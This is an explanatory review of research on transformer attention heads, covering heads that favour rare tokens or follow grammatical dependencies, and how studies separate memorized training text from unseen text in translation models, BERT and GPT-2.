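# Attention to rare tokens and syntactic structure in text a transformer has never seen

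## Attention heads, rare tokens, and what counts as unseen text

A language model is a program that predicts tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every position in the text, a head gives each of the other positions a weight, which determines how much information it takes from there. Researchers have reported that some heads put most of their weight on the least frequent token in a passage, while others link words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object.

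Language models can also reproduce parts of their training text word for word. A head's attention to the rarest token in a passage, or to the object of a verb, can't alone show whether the model is recalling the passage, because every passage has a rarest token and most sentences have a verb, whether or not they were in the training data.

### How an attention head works

At each layer the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token position. A head multiplies the vector at position *i* by three learned matrices and so obtains a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* is a score. The head divides each score by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

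$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

In the example sentence "The curator restored the astrolabe", each word is one token. *d* is 64, so its square root is 8, and the query at "restored" has the following invented dot products with the five keys.

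| Word | Dot product | Divided by 8 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.039 |
| curator | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.105 |
| restored | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.039 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.039 |
| astrolabe | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.778 |

The score of "astrolabe" is three times that of "curator", but the exponential makes its weight more than seven times as large. "Astrolabe" is both the rarest word in the sentence and the object of "restored", so its weight of 0.778 could come from a head that favours rare tokens or from one that links verbs to objects. Telling the two apart requires sentences in which the object is a common word or the rarest word is not the object.

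The model multiplies the head's output by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at "restored". Every other component of the layer also adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers use it as input, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum.

An attention weight measures how much of a value vector the head passed on, but not what the vector contained or whether a later layer used it. Above the first layer, the vector at "astrolabe" also includes information that earlier heads added from other words. Researchers therefore also alter the model and see how its output changes. They may switch a head off (ablation), or replace an internal state with one from another input or another model (an interchange intervention).

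### Encoders, masked models and left-to-right models

The evidence on these heads comes from three kinds of transformer. In a translation model, an encoder processes the whole source sentence, with each position able to attend to every other, and a separate decoder produces the translation. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has only an encoder. It learns to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. OpenAI's GPT models predict each token from the ones before it, and they block attention to later positions by setting those attention weights to zero.

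Because later words are blocked, a left-to-right model at "restored" has only three words available, and the same scores give "curator" a weight of 0.576 and the other two words 0.212 each. A head that connects the verb with its object has to do so from "astrolabe" back to "restored". A head in such a model can favour a rare token only if it has already appeared, so it cannot attend to one that the model is about to predict.

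Left-to-right models can recite a passage because they generate text by continuing it. A translation encoder does not continue text, so a rare-word head in an encoder is weak evidence about recitation. It is still good evidence that training can produce such heads for other reasons.

### Token frequency and dependency relations

The frequency of a token is its count in a stated collection of text, or corpus. As a rule of thumb, the word at rank *r* in the frequency list occurs about 1/*r* times as often as the most common word, so a few words make up much of any text and many others appear only a few times. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) reports that in WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, the name "United States of America" appears about 500 times and "Starlicide" once. A rare word is not always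 a rare token, because many models split uncommon words into common pieces.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, observed that infrequent tokens, such as foreign words and words in capitals, tend to go with high memorization of a document. But the frequency of a token differs from the frequency of a passage. A sentence of common words may occur only once in a corpus, and an obscure surname may appear in a notice that thousands of websites have copied. A model can also learn from its whole corpus that "astrolabe" is rare, and that fact also applies to a sentence written after training ended.

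A dependency relation is a labelled grammatical link in which one word governs another. The example sentence has four, and its root is "restored", because no other word governs it.

| Word | Governed by | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | curator | determiner |
| curator | restored | subject |
| the | astrolabe | determiner |
| astrolabe | restored | direct object |

(Linguists call the governing word the "head" of the pair, a term unrelated to attention heads.) These relations are part of English, not of any one passage, so anyone who knows the language can find the object in a sentence they have never seen. Word order alone is enough to identify some of these relations. Both determiners stand directly before their nouns, so an attention head that always attended most to the next word would get them right without using any grammar. Studies therefore compare attention heads with a positional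 baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common relative position.

### Unseen, non-memorized and extractable text

Studies of memorization often don't distinguish clearly between three kinds of text: text that was absent from training, training text that the model does not reproduce, and training text that it does reproduce.

The standard test for reproduction comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, generates the string exactly by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most likely token at every step. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable if the model produces it from the first four words. In their experiments, the model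 had to reproduce 50 tokens exactly, or about 25 words. Greedy decoding can produce a continuation that is unlikely as a whole. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives a 50-token example in which the first token has a probability of 99% and each of the others 1%. Greedy decoding returns it every time, but random sampling would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸.

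Non-memorized text is training text that fails such a test, so the label depends on the test. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their sample from a model with 6 billion parameters using 50 tokens of context, and 65% using 450 tokens, though the sample deliberately over-represented duplicated text. Training can also leave traces of text that fails the test. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigns to a newer book by the same author. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A study that compares extractable with non-memorized passages is therefore comparing two groups of training text and includes no unseen text.

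Researchers establish that a text is unseen by checking its date and searching the training data for overlap. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took passages that appeared online after the cut-off date of the Pile, the public corpus behind their models, and checked that each shared fewer than 50 characters with it. The search is needed because new texts can quote old ones. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, one of the recent books that Cooper and colleagues used for comparison, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

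Many studies instead use held-out text, the part of a corpus that developers set aside before training. This text may still overlap with the training data, because websites republish articles and generate pages from templates, and a random split leaves copies on both sides. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that 14.35% of held-out examples in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, had a near-duplicate in the training portion. The share was 4.92% for the One Billion Word benchmark, 4.60% for the web corpus C4 and 0.72% for the Wikipedia corpus Wiki-40B. One 61-word passage occurred 61,036 times in C4's training portion and 61 times in its held-out portion.

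Standard test sets have the same weakness. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut the items of 24 benchmarks into 50-character strings and searched for them in large web corpora. They found notable overlap for 12 benchmarks, reaching 40% for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Linguistic corpora that record how long people take to read each word are also exposed. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the source texts are available online for most of five such corpora in English.

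Cooper and colleagues respond with a stricter rule than "held out". They fix a length and a distance, and count a sequence as unseen only if the training data contain no sequence of that length within that distance of it.

### Recall as a counterfactual

Even when a model reproduces text from its training data, it may not be recalling that text. Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which the open model Pythia 6.9B continued a prompt from a list of medical abbreviations with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the entry after it. This matched its training data exactly, and the sequence occurs there only once. But an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training reached that sequence, gave the same continuation.

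How often a model completes text it has not seen depends heavily on the length of the completion. On Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, completed 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of comparable articles from after its cut-off when the test asked for 10 tokens. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Carlini and colleagues ran a similar check with GPT-2, which had a different training corpus from the GPT-Neo models they were studying. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the prompts, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Both corpora came largely from the web, so some of the 6% may be text that both models were trained on.

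What separates recall from general prediction is therefore a counterfactual: would the model have produced this text if the text had not been in its training data? If not, it recalled the text. If so, regularities from the rest of the data were enough. Zhang and colleagues turned this question into a measure, adapting a definition that Vitaly Feldman had proposed in 2020 for classifiers:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

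Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A(S)* is the model trained on it, and *M* is the share of tokens in document *x* that the model predicts correctly. The first average is over models trained with *x*, and the second is over models trained without it. Training runs differ by chance, so a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per corpus, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, while templated notices about stock options scored about 0.04.

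Extractability rises with repetition, whereas this score tends to fall, because removing one copy of a text changes little when others remain. The score therefore depends on what is removed when a model is trained "without the text". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by deleting the sequences that a model could complete and training a new model from scratch. When only exact matches were deleted, the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. When every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of them was deleted, it still completed about 1%, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates count as training data, so the 40% does not prove that models recite text absent from their training data. The objection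 is sound, and Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates for every still-completed sequence they looked up. The two groups disagree more about what counts as a "member" of the training data than about the facts.

The counterfactual, a model trained without the text in question, remains the reference point, although few researchers have the computing power to use it. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times to score 50 passages, and they offer a substitute that takes less computation. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, calls models trained without the sample "the cleanest reference" and approximates them with one pair of models trained on complementary halves of the data, which adds noise. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard. They imagine an English speaker and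 a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it, and so relies less on memory. By their measure, memorization begins only when a model predicts a text better than it would have at any point in training on the other texts alone.

The same comparison works for attention. Huang and colleagues built twin models by training two copies of one checkpoint further, one with chosen sequences and one without. Suppose a head gives "astrolabe" a weight of 0.778 in a twin trained on the sentence about the curator and 0.77 in the other. The weight would then come from general training and would not be evidence of recall. The first model could still be recalling the sentence, though, because the head could pass on different value vectors in the two models, or later layers could turn the same information into a recited sentence in one and an ordinary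 guess in the other.

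## 2019: A rare-word head in translation models, and later searches for it in language models

One of the earliest reports of an attention head that favours rare words came from machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) measured how much each head in a translation encoder contributes to the output and examined what it attends to. A few heads contributed far more than the rest. Most of these attended to a neighbouring token or a grammatically related one, but every model also had a first-layer head that attended to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Later searches in language models have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

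### Ranking the heads of a translation encoder

Voita and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs for each language from WMT, an annual translation competition. They trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from the OpenSubtitles corpus. Each encoder had 48 heads, with eight in each of its six layers. The models had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and the paper's "rare words" are, strictly speaking, rare tokens.

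To rank the heads, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among its parts. The calculation starts from the score of the token that the model rates most likely and works backwards. Each neuron's credit, or relevance, goes to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they supplied. If neuron *v* is a weighted sum of its inputs, the share that goes to input *u* is

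$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 6, with 4 coming from one input and 2 from another. The inputs then receive two thirds and one third of the neuron's relevance, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A head's relevance is the sum over the neurons in its output, divided by the total for all heads in the layer. Voita and colleagues averaged this figure over every token the model generated for a development set.

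Because the method divides by the layer's total, it can identify the most important head in a layer but can't compare heads in different layers. It also ignores the network's non-linear activation functions. It only assigns credit for a prediction the model made, and doesn't test what the model would have predicted without the head.

### Heads for neighbouring words and for grammar

The study counted a head as positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was the token just before or after. A head counted as syntactic if its largest weight fell on a word's partner in a dependency relation at least 10% more often than the positional baseline predicts. The relations came from the CoreNLP parser, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

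Voita and colleagues ran this test on sentences held out of training. For the WMT models, they used 50,000 English sentences from the English–French data. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best head in the two English–Russian models, alongside the positional baseline.

| Relation | Direction of attention | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
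| Subject | verb to subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject | subject to verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Direct object | verb to object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Direct object | object to verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Adjectival modifier | noun to adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjectival modifier | adjective to noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adverbial modifier | verb to adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverbial modifier | adverb to verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

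The strongest evidence for grammar comes from direct objects. On WMT, the best head found the object from the verb 78% of the time, against a baseline of 41%. Articles and adjectives often stand between a verb and its object, so guessing a fixed distance often fails. For adjectives, the score was 74%, only two points above the baseline of 72%, because English adjectives usually stand directly before their nouns.

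The paper doesn't specify whether the 10% threshold means percentage points or a proportion of the baseline, so it is unclear whether some heads meet it. For example, the head that links adverbs to verbs on WMT scores 52 against a baseline of 46, which meets the threshold only if 10% means a proportion.

Subjects were much easier to find in the subtitle model than in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because Russian verbs change their endings with grammatical person. About 91% of the cases in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, where "I" and "you" are common, so finding the subject matters more for translating subtitles. They did not test this explanation.

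The study reports no search for near-duplicates between the held-out sentences and the training data, but such overlap can't explain the result for objects. Lee and colleagues found a near-duplicate share of 14% in a news corpus. Even if the same share of the held-out sentences had near-duplicates in training, and the head got all of those right, the accuracy would rise from 41% to only about 49%. So the head linked verbs to their objects in sentences that the model had not seen.

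### The rare-word head

In all four models, relevance propagation ranked one head in the first layer far above the other seven. Voita and colleagues found that this head pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the subtitle model, it picked the rarest token in 66% of cases and one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences whose tokens were all among the 500 most frequent. In the WMT models, with the same exclusion, it picked one of the two rarest tokens in more than 50% of cases.

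WMT sentences average 24 tokens, against 8 for the subtitles, so the lower figure for WMT doesn't show a weaker preference. In a sentence of average length, a random choice would pick one of the two rarest tokens about 8% of the time in WMT and 25% of the time in the subtitles. By this rough comparison, the head did about three times as well as chance on the subtitles and at least six times as well on WMT.

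Voita and colleagues don't say which sentences they used for these percentages or which corpus they counted the tokens in. They describe held-out sentences only for the test of grammatical relations, so the 66% may be based partly on training sentences and is weaker evidence about unseen text than the 78% for direct objects. Still, the preference appeared in every model, for three target languages and two kinds of text, so recall of particular sentences is unlikely to explain it.

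More seriously, the study doesn't separate frequency from other properties of words. The rarest token in a sentence is often a name or a noun, so the head could be responding to the type of word instead. Telling these apart would require comparing rare and common words of the same type, such as "astrolabe" and "door" as objects of "restored", and Voita and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

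Heads with high relevance usually had high "confidence", which Voita and colleagues define as a head's largest attention weight, averaged over tokens and ignoring the end-of-sentence marker. Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8. The rare-word head had low confidence, although it was the most relevant head in its layer.

They don't explain this, but a head can easily have low confidence and high relevance. Suppose a head gives "astrolabe" a weight of 0.3 at every position and spreads the rest thinly over the other words. Its confidence is only 0.3, but it always attends most to the rarest word and passes information about that word to the whole sentence. Relevance depends on what that information contributes to the translation. Knowing a rare noun probably narrows down the translation much more than knowing "the", so a modest weight on the noun can have a large effect.

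### What pruning removed

Relevance propagation doesn't test what happens without a head, so Voita and colleagues also removed heads. They multiplied the output of each head *i* by a number $g_i$, called a gate, which switches the head off at 0 and leaves it unchanged at 1. They then trained the model further with a penalty for nonzero gates.

The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not zero. But this number changes in jumps, and training by gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. They therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything between, and let training adjust its parameters. The probability that a gate is not zero does change smoothly, so they could add it to the ordinary translation loss:

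$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(1 - P(g_i = 0)\right)$$

A larger λ removes more heads. Nearly all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. For the encoder experiments, the researchers kept the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the functions of the removed heads.

Most heads were dispensable. Removing 38 of the WMT model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, and the full model scored about 30. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with only four encoder heads left. The extra heads did seem to help during training, however. When Voita and colleagues also pruned the decoder, leaving the WMT model with 26 of its 144 heads, it scored 28.90. A new model trained with only those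 26 heads from the start scored 28.41.

When pruned to 17 encoder heads, the subtitle model still had heads of every type, including the rare-word head. With further pruning, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations. In their introduction, Voita and colleagues list positional and syntactic heads, but not the rare-word head, as the last ones pruning removed.

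The rare-word head therefore belonged to the more useful third of the encoder, but the evidence that translation depends on it is weaker than its relevance score suggests. BLEU may also understate the head's value because it counts all words alike, so mistranslating one rare name per page would barely lower a model's BLEU score.

### Does the training task matter?

A head that helps with translation may not help a model trained on a different task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), a follow-up to the translation study, compares translation models with left-to-right language models and BERT-style masked models. It measures how much tokens influence one another's representations. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. Their influence was extreme in every layer of the left-to-right model and in the first layer of the translation model,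 where it is consistent with the rare-word head. In the lower layers of the masked model, however, rare tokens were not the most influential.

The proposed explanation is that masked training makes it risky to rely on any single token, because it hides some tokens and replaces others with random ones, which are often rare and unrelated to the sentence. To test this, the researchers trained new translation and left-to-right models while randomly dropping tokens from the input, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared.

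This is good evidence that the pattern depends on how a model learns to use its input. It also suggests that BERT is unlikely to have a rare-word head in its lower layers, and that GPT-style models are more likely to. But influence is different from attention weight, so the result doesn't establish that left-to-right models have a head like the one in the translation encoder.

### An average over 144 heads in BERT

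Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, compared attention weights in BERT-base with word frequency. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens each, through the model and averaged each token's attention weight over all 144 heads (12 layers of 12). They then compared these averages with the tokens' frequency ranks in a reconstruction of BERT's training data. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.06, or almost no relation.

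This is partly because a few very common tokens receive very large weights. These are the classification token at the start of BERT's input, the separator tokens after each passage, full stops and commas. When they are excluded, the correlation rises to 0.28, which means the average head in BERT tends to give slightly more weight to rarer words among the remaining tokens.

Even a correlation of zero would not rule out a rare-word head, because a head that singles out the rarest token in each passage affects only one token in 122. Suppose one of the 144 heads did this perfectly, and strongly enough to give that token the highest average weight, while the other tokens' weights had no relation to frequency. The correlation over all tokens would then be only about 0.02, and other heads that favour common words could cancel it. The average can show that BERT as a whole doesn't sort words by frequency,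 but finding a specialised head requires examining the heads one by one.

Kobayashi and colleagues' main point is that a head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. They multiplied each value vector by the head's output matrix and measured the length of the result. A large weight on a short vector adds little to the output. In the example "The curator restored the astrolabe", the head gave "astrolabe" a weight of 0.778 and "curator" a weight of 0.105. If the transformed vector for "curator" were ten times as long as the one for "astrolabe", "curator" would contribute more. Differences of that size do occur, since the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the BERT head where they varied most.

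These vectors were longer for rarer words. The correlation between their length and frequency rank was 0.75, or 0.69 without punctuation and special tokens. BERT therefore takes more information from rare words without giving them much larger weights. Separator tokens receive large weights, but their vectors are so short that they contribute little.

Both findings limit what attention weights can show about a model's use of rare words. A model may rely heavily on rare words without having a rare-word head, and a head that attends mostly to rare tokens may pass on very little information from them.

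### Individual heads in BERT after ranking training

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, did examine heads separately, though only in the last layer. Search engines have long used inverse document frequency, which is higher for terms that are rarer in a collection of documents, because a rare term in a query is a better clue to what the user wants. Choi and colleagues calculated it as the negative logarithm of a token's probability in MS MARCO, a collection of 3.2 million documents. For each head, they measured how well it correlated with the attention weights from the classification token to the words of a search query.

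In ordinary BERT, ten of the twelve heads had negative correlations, as low as −0.351, so they gave larger weights to common tokens. The highest correlation was 0.078. After Choi and colleagues trained the model to rank documents, two heads reached 0.440 and 0.513. With prefix-tuning, a different training method, the same two heads reached 0.531 and 0.501. Most of the heads that had favoured common tokens did so more strongly after either kind of training.

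BERT's last layer therefore had no clear rare-token head until the model learned a task in which rare words are informative. The comparison covers only one layer and one position in the query, so BERT may have a rare-token head elsewhere. In Kobayashi and colleagues' average, heads that favor rare tokens would partly cancel out heads that favor common ones.

The same study helps explain how a first-layer head could recognise rare tokens without a table of word counts. When Choi and colleagues fitted a linear formula to BERT's input vectors, it predicted inverse document frequency with a correlation of 0.970 on test data, compared with 0.036 for random vectors. A head's keys are also a linear function of its input, so a first-layer head with the right key matrix could give rare tokens high scores. The correlation fell to 0.802 by the last layer of ordinary BERT, so this information is easiest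 to read at the start of the network. That fits the position of the rare-word head in the translation models, although nobody has run the same test on them.

### Keyword and stopword heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has six heads in its first layer that collect information from roughly the previous 50 tokens, with less weight on more distant ones. Among these, head 6 gives more weight to keywords, head 8 gives more to stopwords such as "the" and "of", and head 9 treats the two fairly evenly.

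Together these six heads produce something close to a weighted list of recent tokens, regardless of order. Neurons in the same layer use this list to detect the kind of text, such as a religious passage or one in British English. This is an ordinary use for a preference for rare words, and it works equally well on new text because a few distinctive words can identify the topic of a passage the model has never seen. But head 6 differs from the head that picks the rarest token in a sentence, because it spreads its attention over many tokens and a "keyword" is a looser notion than a token with a low count.

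Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, compared GPT-2's first layer directly with token counts. They worked mainly from the model's learned parameters, without running text through it. Before the softmax, they wrote the score that position *i* gives to position *j* as

$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^{\top} + b\, x_j^{\top}$$

Here *x* is the input vector at each position, and *W* and *b* combine the head's query and key parameters. The term with *W* depends on both tokens, while the term with *b* depends only on the token that receives attention. The *b* term therefore raises or lowers that token's attention score by the same amount whatever the other tokens are. Since each input vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, Kamoda and colleagues could separate the token's contribution to this term.

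They compared that part with token counts in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. Rarer tokens tended to have higher bonuses, with Spearman correlations of −0.68 for head 7 and −0.31 for head 1. The bonus also considerably affected the final attention weights.

Both heads favour rare tokens to some extent, but each mainly does something else. Head 7 joins the pieces of words and names. When Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens", the token with the highest two-token part of the score, out of GPT-2's 50,257, was "sap", which completes "sapiens". Another part of the score favours nearby positions. Head 1 gives its highest scores to earlier copies of the current token. Favouring rare tokens probably helps with joining word pieces, since a fragment such as "sap" is less common than most whole words around it.

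The result may not carry over to recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which have no bias parameters in these calculations and so lack the term with *b*. They could still develop a similar preference through *W*, for instance if all token vectors shared a component. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-Neo 125M, an older left-to-right model, head 2 in layer 1 has the attention that correlates most with rare tokens.

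### Predicting a rare token and attending to one

Jing Liu's *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), an ablation study of larger models, seems to suggest the opposite. It examined how GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M handle rare tokens, using 25,088 tokens from the web corpus C4. Liu switched off neurons in the last feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and measured the change in the model's loss. For rare tokens, but not common ones, a group of 15 to 20 neurons had a larger effect than the general trend across neurons predicted.

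Liu then asked whether particular attention heads supply these neurons with information. In Pythia-410M, switching off the most important head reduced the neurons' activity by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 8.2% and 7.4%. Switching off all the heads in a layer reduced activity by 42% and 45% in the two models, respectively. The attention patterns for rare and common tokens also had a correlation of 0.89. Liu concludes that attention has no dedicated routes for rare tokens.

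This doesn't contradict the translation result, because predicting a rare token and attending to one are different tasks. After "The curator restored the", a left-to-right model may have to predict the rare token "astrolabe", which it can't attend to yet. One step later it can attend to "astrolabe", but the next token is probably a common one, such as a full stop. A head that always attends to the rarest token so far would be active in both cases, so the attention patterns for rare and common predictions would look alike, as Liu found.

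Liu's ablations covered layers 20 to 30, according to the paper's appendix, whereas the translation models' rare-word head is in the first layer. The definition of "rare" is also unclear. The main text splits the sample at its median frequency, so half of it counts as rare, but the appendix defines rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in OpenWebText and common ones as those with more than 10,000. Liu's results are evidence against a special path from later heads to a small group of output neurons, but they provide little evidence about heads near the input.

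### The attention each token receives in 67 models

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They ran 850 documents from the Pile through 67 open models with 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters. To profile how much attention each token in a document receives from the whole model, they added up the attention it received from later positions across all heads, taking account of the length of the vectors that the heads passed on.

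These profiles were largely similar across models. After the effect of position was removed, a model's profile had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 models, but a correlation of only 0.02 with the consensus for a different document. So the profile depends mostly on the text, even though the models came from different developers and had different training data.

Maiorca and colleagues then tried to predict the consensus from properties of the words in 550 English documents, using plain attention weights without the vector lengths. Grammatical role, which included part of speech and dependency relation, was the best single predictor. Surface form, such as length and capital letters, came next, followed by how predictable the word and its successor were, and then word frequency. All the properties together reached a correlation of 0.52, and leaving out frequency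 made little difference.

A word's frequency is therefore somewhat related to the attention it receives, but other properties predict most of what frequency predicts. This strengthens the doubt about the translation study, because some of a head's apparent preference for rare words could be a preference for names, nouns or surprising words. But the profile adds up all the heads, so, like Kobayashi and colleagues' average, it would barely show a single head that picks the rarest token.

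The profile also appears early in training. At the start, the profile of Pythia-410M was almost unrelated to those of four fully trained models. Agreement began to rise only once Pythia predicted text better than a simple model that uses counts of adjacent token pairs. Most of the rise had occurred by step 8,000 of 143,000, and the final correlation was 0.84. Maiorca and colleagues followed only one training run, but the timing suggests that the profile comes from learning to predict text in general.

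The documents were not unseen text for every model, because several, including Pythia, were trained on the Pile. Maiorca and colleagues also gave the models documents with the words in random order and sequences of random tokens, neither of which could have been in any model's training data. Among the Pythia models and others with the same tokenizer, the correlation with the consensus was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts covered fewer characters, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the models still agreed considerably about which tokens to attend to.

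## 2019 to 2021: Heads that follow grammatical dependencies in language models

The translation encoders that Voita and colleagues examined had heads that linked verbs to their objects. In the same year, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found similar heads in BERT, which was trained without grammatical labels. One of them picks out a direct object's verb 87% of the time. But no single BERT head recovers the structure of whole sentences well, and it is still unclear how much these heads rely on grammar and how much on familiar word pairs.

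### Scoring BERT's heads

Grammatical relations hold between words, but attention weights hold between tokens, and BERT splits some words into several tokens (about 8% of words in this test). Clark and colleagues therefore converted the token weights into word weights. They added up the weights to a split word's pieces and averaged the weights from those pieces. Suppose BERT splits "astrolabe" in two. If the weights from "restored" to the pieces are 0.5 and 0.2, the weight to the whole word is 0.7. If the weights from the pieces to "restored" are 0.8 and 0.4, the weight from the whole word is 0.6. The converted weights from each word still add up to 1.

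They then treated each of the 144 heads in BERT-base as a classifier. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word to which it gives the most attention weight, ignoring the special tokens that BERT adds to its input. They tested the heads on sentences from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a corpus with grammatical annotations.

The table gives the percent accuracy of the best head and the positional baseline for eight relations. Each arrow points from the attending word to the word that should receive the largest weight, and "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

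| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the → astrolabe | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | astrolabe → restored | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | in → museum | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjectival modifier | old → astrolabe | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | museum → curator | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | curator → restored | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
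| Adverbial modifier | carefully → restored | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 |
| Clause governed by a verb | restored → said | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |

Direct objects provide some of the strongest evidence, as they did in the translation models. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head is only 0.2 points above the baseline, so it may just attend to the next word. The same head, 4-10, seems to use more than position for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was carefully restored", where it scores 82.5% against a baseline of 40.5%.

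For every relation except prepositions, the best results came from the governed word attending to its governor. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because each word has only one governor, while a verb may govern several words. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) adapts the scoring to GPT-2-type models by using the larger of the two weights between a pair of words, since the weight from the earlier word to the later one is always zero. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a similar score to study when such heads appear during training.

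Head 8-10 has no obvious function when the current word is not an object. Words other than nouns mostly attend to BERT's separator token in this head, and separators receive more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues also calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to separators hardly affect BERT's prediction loss. They conclude that attending to a separator may be a way for a head to do nothing.

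### Whether BERT had seen the test sentences

BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, a collection of books. The test sentences come from a newspaper, so most of them were probably not in the training data. But Clark and colleagues don't report checking for overlap, and Wikipedia articles sometimes quote newspapers.

By the same calculation as for the translation models, overlap could explain the result for direct objects only if 78% of the objects were in sentences that BERT had already seen. The findings about separators, however, come from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia, so they probably describe BERT's behaviour on its own training text.

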